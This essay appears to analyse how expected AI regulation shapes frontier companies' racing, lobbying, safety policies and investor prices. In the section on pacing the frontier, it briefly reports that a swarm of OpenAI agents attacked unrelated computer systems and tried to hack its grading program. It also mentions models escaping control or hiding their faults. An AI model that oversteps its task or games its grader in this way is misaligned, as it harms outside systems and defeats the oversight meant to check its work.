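OpenAI does not seem to have rushed to beat the one important deadline that has passed. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the model to get two extra years to comply. This is weak evidence, because fines were still a year away and OpenAI had already signed the EU code. But if OpenAI had cared much about the extra time, it would probably have found a way to launch a week earlier.

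Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay was six weeks. The company was calling for binding rules at the time of the delay, so expecting regulation does not always make a developer hurry.

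Some investors believe that the rules will only get stricter. In June 2026, the venture capital firm Tusk Ventures wrote in *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* that AI regulation was probably the most permissive it would ever be. That belief could motivate companies to rush to launch, but it doesn't show that they did. Tusk Ventures advised companies to prepare for regulation, not to launch sooner, and to push for standards that their own products already met, ideally ones that no competitor could meet.

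A rush would also be hard to spot from outside. Frontier companies release models so often that one will usually appear shortly before any deadline, and competition alone gives them a reason to hurry. Better evidence would be an unusual cluster of launches just before a deadline, especially in the countries where it applied, or internal documents linking a launch date to a rule. For the EU's high-risk rules, researchers could look for systems that a company sold to a single customer in late 2027 and then left unchanged.

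### A limit on using new models to build the next

An early rush could matter more if a future rule restricted research rather than sales. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports a waiting period before developers can use a much more capable model to help build its successor. If that rule exempted existing models, the exemption would be worth far more than one for a product that will soon be out of date. The exempt model could help its developer build a better one, which could speed up later research, so a short head start might last.

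Suppose a law takes effect on 1 July and requires developers to wait 90 days after finishing such a model. Company A finishes its model on 20 June, and Company B expects to finish on 10 July. The table shows when each could use its model for research.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | From 20 June | From 10 July | 20 days |
| The law spares models already in use | From 20 June | From 8 October | 110 days |
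| The law covers existing models too | 20 to 30 June, then from 18 September | From 8 October | 20 days, plus 11 days of use in June |

If the law exempts models already in use, Company A gains 90 days on its rival without doing anything. But Company B has the strongest reason to take risks. Finishing by 30 June, ten days ahead of schedule, would let it start using its model 100 days sooner. It probably can't train the model faster, because frontier companies already use most of their computing power. The easiest way to save ten days would be to cut the safety tests. The law would then have made a dangerous model more likely, at least until it took effect.

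If the law covers existing models, finishing ten days early lets Company B start uninterrupted use only ten days sooner, as it would with no law. Company A still benefits from its 11 days in June, because it keeps the code and ideas the model produced. But this advantage is small compared with the extra 90 days.

Covering every existing model could be disruptive if developers already relied on models several months old. Legislators could avoid this by introducing the bill on 1 March, for example, and exempting only models in use by then. Companies could keep their established tools, but neither A nor B could escape the wait by finishing in June. Some developers would object that this punished them for something that was legal when they did it, but the law would restrict only what they did with the model from July, and they would have known about the restriction since March.

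An earlier date works only if companies can't see it coming. If they already expected the bill in January, they could rush to deploy new models before March. Even then, they would have less time to prepare, and know less about what the bill would cover, than if a law announced its cut-off months ahead. Long notice gives firms more chance to exploit the old terms, as the Landesbanken did when they borrowed heavily in the last four years of their guarantee. Legislators could still give developers time to prepare for a new safety standard, as long as models launched during that time had to meet it by the same date as all other models.

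## What AI companies say about wanting regulation, and what they do

Amodei has asked Congress for a waiting period that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. It is unusual for a company to ask for limits on itself. Banks lobbied against Basel III, and the drug makers' trade association fought Medicare's price negotiations in court. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have been asking for regulation since 2023, though they have often opposed the bills that legislators proposed.

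A request for regulation is weak evidence of what a company wants, because a company gives up little by asking. It might want to slow down but fear that its rivals won't. It might also want to burden those rivals, head off a harsher law, or have a reason to carry on as before until the rule arrives. These motives have different consequences for risk, and the best way to tell them apart is to compare what companies said with what they did.

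### From licences to lobbying

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licences of companies that broke safety rules. Congress did not create the agency, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been adapting to a different audience, since Republicans now controlled the Senate and wanted fewer rules.

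OpenAI was already more cautious about regulation in its lobbying than Altman was in his testimony. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed the EU in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act.

The companies then had to take sides on two California bills. SB 1047, from 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said that Congress should set the rules. Anthropic asked for a weaker version, in which the state could not sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of its changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. The governor vetoed the bill.

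In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower transparency law now in force. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies that met federal or European standards as already complying with California's.

Companies and their executives also pay for political campaigns. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a group with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

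In a June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for more than SB 53 required. He wrote that transparency laws had been all that seemed politically possible, but were not enough. He wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic told Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

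Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published plans of their own. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three men wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about the US government's role. The disagreement matters because a testing body that can only publish its results deters much less than one that can stop a release.

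### The call for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei adopted the letter's phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire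 internet.

The essay proposes that each company first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, particularly China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

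Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but it did not do the same for the limits on pace, which Amodei said needed coordination across the industry. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. For one, rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel under antitrust law. Drug makers had a similar problem in 1993, when the Justice Department refused to let them enforce a common limit on price increases.

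Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the call, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Axios later reported that Hassabis also backed it. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

President Trump opposed new regulation and mocked Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel". *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, argued that Trump was foolish to say AI needed no rules, but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Karpf, a critic of the industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

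### A weaker bill behind the scenes

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

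Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the Frontier Act, which was already before Congress. The article argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it could rule out stronger regulation later.

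The draft's threshold for blocking a model would also have suited Anthropic. Officials banned two of its models in June because of a flaw that the company says exposed only minor weaknesses. If so, the flaw would probably not have met the threshold. Had that threshold been the government's only ground for stopping a model, Anthropic would have had little reason to fear another such ban.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft bill only turned the company's June proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. He said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but objected that this one was a bad starting point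 for negotiations. Semafor's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Within days, Anthropic promised to revise part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What Anthropic did without waiting

In his next essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for much more than was in the leaked draft. He outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. He still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

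The essay also announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). It has delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

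| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each company | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic | Announced |
| Six-week delay to the next model | Anthropic | Under way |
| Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | All frontier companies in the US | Needs a law |
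| Common limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries | Needs government support |
| Coordination with China | Governments | A hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much caution depends on a common rule. Amodei said the voluntary wait could grow over time.

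The pause on general releases could reduce the chance that criminals misuse a new model. It does less to reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build its successor. The 14-day wait addresses that danger directly, though two weeks is a short time to study a system that may be good at hiding its faults.

Anthropic can afford delays better than most companies. If the six-week delay cost it a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, the loss would be about $0.8 billion at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion. That is less than 1 percent of the $131 billion it had on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The larger danger is that customers move to a rival and stay there. But even an affordable delay is a stronger signal than an essay, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could have published the essay without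 delaying anything.

The reaction was cooler than in September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative National Review, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Axios, Sacks, the White House adviser who had ruled out a bailout a year earlier, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit.

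### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it also had to describe its attitude to safety and regulation in a legal document, the prospectus. Like the drug makers' statements to investors, a prospectus is more reliable than an essay in some respects. But lawyers also list many unlikely risks in prospectuses so that nobody can later complain that they weren't warned, so a warning in one is weak evidence of what the company expects.

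The prospectus was more cautious about pacing than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz read it as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the plan would work only if the whole industry took part. He also read it as saying that the company's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. So Anthropic was asking for a speed limit on the activity it told investors it needed to compete. These positions are compatible if the speed limit binds every company.

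Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the six-week delay that Amodei described at the end of November. If so, the company's stated reason for that delay was security, not expected regulation.

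Shareholders can do little to stop such delays. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. The law also requires the company to balance its owners' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. Customers, staff who could join a competitor, and the bills for computing power described earlier can still put pressure on the company to race.

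Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that its views on safety might lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. It listed investigations, selective enforcement, lost contracts and visa problems for its staff as possible consequences, and said export controls on its models could return. It still expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

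This fear has a basis. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic had objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September.

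Apart from any wish to slow down, a company in this position has reason to want a statute that defines when officials may block a model, because it would limit their discretion and also apply to rivals with better political connections. This would explain why Anthropic wants the government to have the power to stop releases but tried to define that power narrowly.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

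Companies have also made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards that its most dangerous models need. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax them if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened and publicly announce the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

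Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 percent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to any level above 60 percent if it judged that this added little to the overall risk. It might well decide so, because attackers could already use the rival's model. The least careful company with a sufficiently capable model would then set the minimum for the others. A law that made the rival block 90 percent would improve both companies' safeguards.

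The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds. If the chance of a disaster is 10 percent and five companies each add one percentage point, each can say its own contribution is small, but together they have raised the chance to 15 percent.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with the stricter promise that the company would stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up with the dangers. By October 2024 the policy had a clause, much like OpenAI's, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to create the same danger without them. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

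In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally. The revised policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the world could become less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had become more concerned with competitiveness. According to Time magazine, the company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

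Anthropic gave weaker prospects for regulation as one reason for weakening its safety promise. This case differs from most of the evidence about deterrence, which concerns rules that threaten the firm itself, because the missing rule would have restrained Anthropic's rivals. The company's explanation is plausible, but it was also convenient, since the old promise might soon have forced the company to stop while it was growing extremely fast.

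In an amendment to its prospectus on 2 November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach its revised policy's threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. The 14-day wait followed within three weeks. The policy may have led to the wait, or Amodei's worries about self-improving AI may explain both the policy and the wait.

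### How the expected rule changes the race

An example shows why it matters which rule companies expect. Suppose two AI companies are equally far along. Each can race, by cutting its safety tests to finish a model sooner, or hold back. The numbers are invented and measure what a company gains from racing compared with holding back, whatever its rival does.

| What happens later | Gain from racing |
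|---|---|
| No rule | 1 |
| A rule that freezes the companies' positions | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A rule that penalises untested models | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Regulation might strictly limit the pace of AI progress, which would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limit began. A company that expects such a limit has more reason to race now, because being ahead would be more valuable.

If the penalising rule comes with probability q and there is otherwise no rule, the average gain from racing is

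q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 2q

The company should hold back if q, the chance of the penalty, is above one half. Racing is worth 0.2 if the chance is 40 percent, but it loses 0.2 if the chance is 60 percent.

If there is also a chance f of the freezing rule instead, the average gain becomes 1 − 2q + 2f, so the company holds back only if q is above one half plus f. If f is 10 percent, the penalising rule must be more than 60 percent likely. If f is 25 percent or more, q cannot be high enough, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

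A campaign for regulation can change behaviour before any law passes. Rivals have more reason to test their models if Amodei's essays persuade them that a penalty for untested models is coming. But if the essays lead them to expect a limit on progress, they have more reason to get ahead before it takes effect, unless the limit will cover existing models or apply from a date that has already passed.

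The example can also explain why a company might race while sincerely asking for a rule. Suppose each company loses 1.5 when its rival races, through lost customers and a greater danger of a disaster that hurts both. If no rule is expected, both race, and each ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Both would be better off if neither raced, since each would then end up with zero. But a company that held back alone would lose the full 1.5. A rule that made both hold back would therefore help both.

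### Four explanations for "regulate us"

Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies are begging the government to regulate them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. The table lists four possible motives and the behaviour we would expect from each.

| Motive | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
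| To escape a race | Supports specific rules that are costly to itself; takes some costly steps alone |
| To burden rivals | Supports rules that hurt smaller or trailing companies more |
| To forestall harsher law | Promotes a mild bill when a stronger one is advancing; wants to override state laws |
| To justify carrying on | Cites the lack of a common rule as a reason not to slow down; takes no costly steps alone |

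Anthropic's actions in the autumn of 2026 are the best evidence that an AI company really wants to escape a race. It gave outsiders access, delayed a model and imposed a wait on its own research while its competitors were not legally required to do the same. It also kept calling for regulation after this had made it unpopular with the government. The employees' letter is further evidence, although many employees own shares and so have some of the same interests as their companies.

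There is much less evidence of this kind for OpenAI, Google and Musk's companies. Their leaders supported Amodei's September call, but supporting a rule that doesn't yet exist doesn't require them to do anything. Musk's support for SB 1047 was more informative, because the bill was specific and could have passed. The voluntary White House accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, so it may soon be clearer which of the other companies will accept them.

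It is reasonable to suspect that companies want to burden their rivals, because a fixed compliance cost is easier for a large company to bear. If a safety audit cost $20 million a year, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million but would hardly matter to Anthropic. However, some AI bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to an article in Lawfare. Start-ups dispute that such thresholds protect them, and they could be right if, for example, large customers demanded the same audits from every supplier.

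A speed limit, by contrast, would mainly bind the largest companies. Karpf points out that Anthropic is ahead, which suggests that it could gain from a rule that preserved its lead. But a rule that made companies wait before using much stronger models would also delay the leader first, while its rivals caught up. The leaders of three competing companies supported the September call, and they had little reason to do so if they thought its purpose was to keep them behind. Self-interest could still explain their support, because they might all gain at the expense of companies that have not yet reached the frontier. Amodei openly wants to hold back Chinese developers through export controls, though his stated reason is security.

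The leaked draft is the strongest evidence that companies want to prevent stricter laws. Anthropic circulated this mild bill, which would have overridden some state laws, while a stronger one was before Congress. OpenAI's response to SB 53 and its preference for a federal law over SB 1047 fit the same pattern, though a company might also prefer one national law because it is easier to follow. However, Anthropic's November proposals were much stronger than the draft and included a government power to block risky training. A company that only wanted to prevent strict regulation would not have raised that possibility itself, though the backlash may have pushed Anthropic further than it had planned to go.

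In the meantime, all the companies have mostly carried on. The February change to Anthropic's policy and the clause in OpenAI's framework both treat rivals' behaviour as a reason for a company to do less on its own. Amodei makes a broader argument for staying in the race, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a leading company that acts responsibly puts pressure on the others to copy it, because the best researchers and some customers prefer such a company. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. His argument could be true, but it can justify almost any amount of racing, because a company can always say it needs to lead to set an example.

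Anthropic's delay shows that it did not use the missing rule as an excuse to do nothing. But two weeks is much shorter than 60 to 90 days, and the company gave better security as the reason for the longest delay it has disclosed. Its behaviour fits a company that would like everyone to slow down and will accept a small disadvantage to do so first, but will not risk its position. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before January, it will be much easier to tell how large a disadvantage Anthropic will accept.

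## What investors' prices show

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that governments might single the company out. Investors lose money if they misjudge how much such warnings matter, so the prices they pay for shares and bonds are another way to find out what people expect governments to do.

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect and the return they require for the risk. If a company will earn $10 a share every year and investors require 10 percent, the share is worth 10 ÷ 0.10 = $100. News of an AI law might lead investors to expect only $9 a year, which would lower the price to $90. Or they might still expect $10 but require 11.1 percent because the company's future has become harder to predict, which would also lower the price to about $90.

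Neither a fall nor a rise in the price shows how carefully the company tests its models. The price could fall because the law will force the company to spend more on testing, which would reduce safety risk. It could also fall because the law will take future profits however careful the company is, which leads the company to take more risk in the simple model described earlier. A rise is just as ambiguous, since investors may expect a rescue, weak enforcement or a rule that keeps out competitors.

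### Reactions to new AI rules

Investors began to price in the EU's AI Act long before it applied. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied share prices around the time the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns than others. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU regulators helps a company cope with new EU rules.

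The pattern was stronger for high-risk AI, which the Act regulates most heavily, and for companies that already had experience with compliance. Differences in size, foreign business or lobbying did not explain it. Investors apparently expected the Act to hurt some companies' competitors more than the companies themselves. If so, the Act gave the favoured companies more future profit to protect, although they may only have lost less than others.

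American investors seem to have been less pleased by President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) ranked companies by how much they talked about AI in conference calls with investors. Over the ten days after the order, shares in the top fifth did 1.84 percent worse than shares in the bottom fifth. The gap shrank when Shen left out large companies. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the companies that talked most about AI did 1.49 percent better, mainly because of small companies. Shen concludes that regulation matters most for large companies that already use AI heavily, while smaller ones have more to gain from new technology.

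The result for the order depends on a single event, and other events in those ten days, including the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, may also have affected share prices. A second test could check whether the same companies gained when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That result would also be hard to interpret, because a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a sharp fall in AI shares a week later.

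Kris Shen also found that from 2009 to 2024, large companies with a strong focus on AI returned 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points a month more than large companies that rarely mentioned AI, after adjusting for standard measures of risk. Shen theorizes that investors demanded this extra return because regulation could hurt these companies. But the companies may have done better than anyone expected. Option prices, which reflect what investors expect in advance, also implied an extra return, of 0.45 to 0.73 percent a month. That makes luck a less convincing explanation, but investors might have been worried about something other than regulation, such as a collapse in demand for AI.

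### A measure of news called "misinformation"

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, a later study by Yanhui Shen (2026), looked for a lasting link between AI news and share prices rather than a reaction to one event. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Software grouped the articles' words into topics, which Shen matched to an existing list of AI dangers to produce four daily measures of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each share responded to unexpected changes in each measure, and checked whether the most responsive shares earned different returns the following month.

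Only the misinformation measure had a reliable effect. Shares that tended to rise with it earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more than shares that tended to fall when it rose, after adjusting for standard influences such as company size. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.43 percent and could have been due to chance. A second statistical method gave stronger evidence, and the effect was significant in all 30 versions Shen tried.

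Yanhui Shen thinks this measure captures how clear AI policy is. Shares that do well when the rules become clearer do badly when the rules become less clear, so investors would want a higher return for holding them. The evidence for Shen's interpretation is indirect. The measure comes from a single topic that mixes elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Shen looked at the articles behind the measure's highest peaks, found that many were about the AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary promises, and inferred that more news of this kind meant clearer rules.

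But newspapers also write more about a policy while politicians are fighting over it, which is when the rules are least clear. If the measure captured clarity, it should also tend to fall when a standard index of uncertainty about economic policy rises, yet the two are almost unrelated. (The index covers all economic policy, so AI may be too small a part of it to matter.)

The differences in responsiveness between shares were also short-lived. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the gap between the top and bottom groups was only about 5 percent of its earlier size. None of the topics matched the list's category for AI safety failures, so the study can't show whether investors care about such failures.

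### Italy bans ChatGPT for a month

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority surprised investors by banning ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. It counted companies in information and professional services as highly exposed, because ChatGPT can help with much of their work.

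During the ban, the exposed Italian companies did 8.7 percent worse than the comparison predicted. More than half of this gap arises because exposed companies in the other countries did 4.7 percent better than the rest. The estimates imply that exposed companies in Italy did only about 4 percent worse than the rest. Small and recently founded companies lost the most. The Italian market as a whole did not clearly react.

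Even 4 percent is a larger fall than a one-month interruption would justify. If investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, one month's profit is only about 0.6 percent of its value. So either investors feared longer or wider restrictions, or something else depressed these shares. The exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after the ban ended. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this could reflect lasting uncertainty about privacy rules. That would be an effect of expected regulation, but we would also see no recovery if the ban had not caused the fall.

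The ban seems to have affected people's work much less than it affected share prices. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir, 2024) found mixed effects on the output of 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An earlier version found that coding recovered within a few days, and that more people searched for ways around the ban.

The ban may also have made prices less reliable. The later journal article by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts of the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate.

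### Laws already in force

State and local AI laws in the US seem to have reassured investors. William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois, found that these laws made companies less risky for their shareholders. One reason, according to Gies College of Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025), is that companies hired executives to monitor harm from AI and ensure compliance. This hiring is closer to evidence of caution than a price change alone. But the risk to shareholders includes fines and lawsuits, and an executive who prevents fines does not necessarily prevent accidents.

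The same researchers found in a second paper that AI laws reduced innovation, largely because the laws were inconsistent and left companies unsure what they could do. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that American companies invested less when they faced unfamiliar proposals. It is also compatible with Kris Shen's result, because investors can dislike uncertainty about future rules and still be relieved when a modest law arrives.

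Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 announcements about AI by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The companies' shares lost an average of 0.176 percent over three days, or €88 million for a company worth €50 billion. Investors reacted less badly to announcements that described a specific technology or a partnership with AI specialists. Mentioning EU rules such as the AI Act had no significant effect, but investors may still have taken the Act into account, because a company that mentions a law usually tells them nothing new about it.

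### Why these studies say little about frontier companies

Most of the companies in these studies use AI rather than build the most capable models, and the same rule can affect the two groups in opposite ways. If a law requires developers to test their models for longer, a bank that uses those models may become more valuable because it faces fewer costly errors, while the developer loses sales during the delay. The Italian ban hurt companies by taking away a useful tool, which is different from the prospect of a fine for releasing a dangerous model.

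OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the periods these studies cover. Google and Meta did, but investors valued them largely for their advertising businesses, so even important news about frontier AI might have barely moved their share prices. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, which is too short a history for most event studies.

### Could prices reveal an expected rescue?

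Share prices are a poor way to tell whether investors expect a bailout or penalties. Expecting a bailout that spares owners raises the price and expecting penalties lowers it, so if the price barely moves, investors may expect both or neither. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the two expectations partly exclude each other, because the more likely an AI disaster is to provoke a crackdown, the less likely it is to end in a bailout.

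Bonds are a better test, as they were for banks, because the gap between the interest rates that risky and safe companies pay should shrink when lenders expect a rescue. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of failing each year and another has a 4 percent chance, and lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if either failed without a rescue.

| Chance of a rescue | Extra interest for the safer company | Extra interest for the riskier company | Difference |
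|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 points | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 80 percent | 0.12 points | 0.48 points | 0.36 points |
| Certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected penalties would not shrink this difference. Lenders would charge a company more if its products were dangerous enough to bring fines or lawsuits that could bankrupt it.

Lenders distinguish between the large technology companies that are paying for AI data centres. In July 2026, the annual price of five-year insurance against default on Oracle's debt reached a record 2.03 percent of the amount insured, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. For Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta, it was between 0.57 and 0.78 percent. Oracle had four times as much debt as cash, while the other three had more cash than debt.

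The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had found the same pattern in March. Its *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* shows that the price of this insurance rose most for companies with lower credit ratings. IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's magazine, sees Oracle's rising costs as a sign that investors are not ignoring financial risk.

These prices show that lenders do not consider a rescue of Oracle certain, but they could still consider one likely. If lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, a price of 2.03 percent fits either a 3.4 percent yearly chance of default with no hope of rescue, or a 6.8 percent chance with the state stepping in half the time. GlobalCapital found it surprising that the gap between Oracle and the others was not wider. Hopes of a rescue or confidence in Oracle's future profits could explain that.

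A low interest rate doesn't prove that lenders expect a rescue either. In February 2026 Alphabet borrowed in the US at less than 1 percentage point above the government's rate, according to Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* (2026). But Alphabet's finances are strong enough to explain the low rate even if lenders expect no help from the state.

To tell whether bond prices reflect an expected rescue or good finances, researchers need an estimate of default risk that does not come from those prices. *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*, published by the insurer Allianz in September 2026, came closest to providing one. It used company accounts and share prices to estimate the credit risk of eight very large companies, including Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. For most of them, its estimates agreed with market prices and credit ratings, which gives little sign of a hidden guarantee.

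However, the companies also had large debts that did not appear on their balance sheets. Including these raised their debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average and lowered their estimated credit rating by one or two steps, yet bond prices hardly reflected them. Lenders might ignore such debts if they counted on a rescue, but a simpler explanation, from Allianz, is that the companies are still so far from default that the extra debt matters little to lenders.

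Some investors say openly that they expect help. Tiger Brokers' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* quotes James Pruskowski, a managing director at an asset management firm, who compared AI to the American highway system and called it "too big to fail". A few such opinions don't show what most lenders believe. Berndt and colleagues estimated the chance of rescue that lenders assume for large American banks, but there seems to be no similar published estimate for any frontier AI company.

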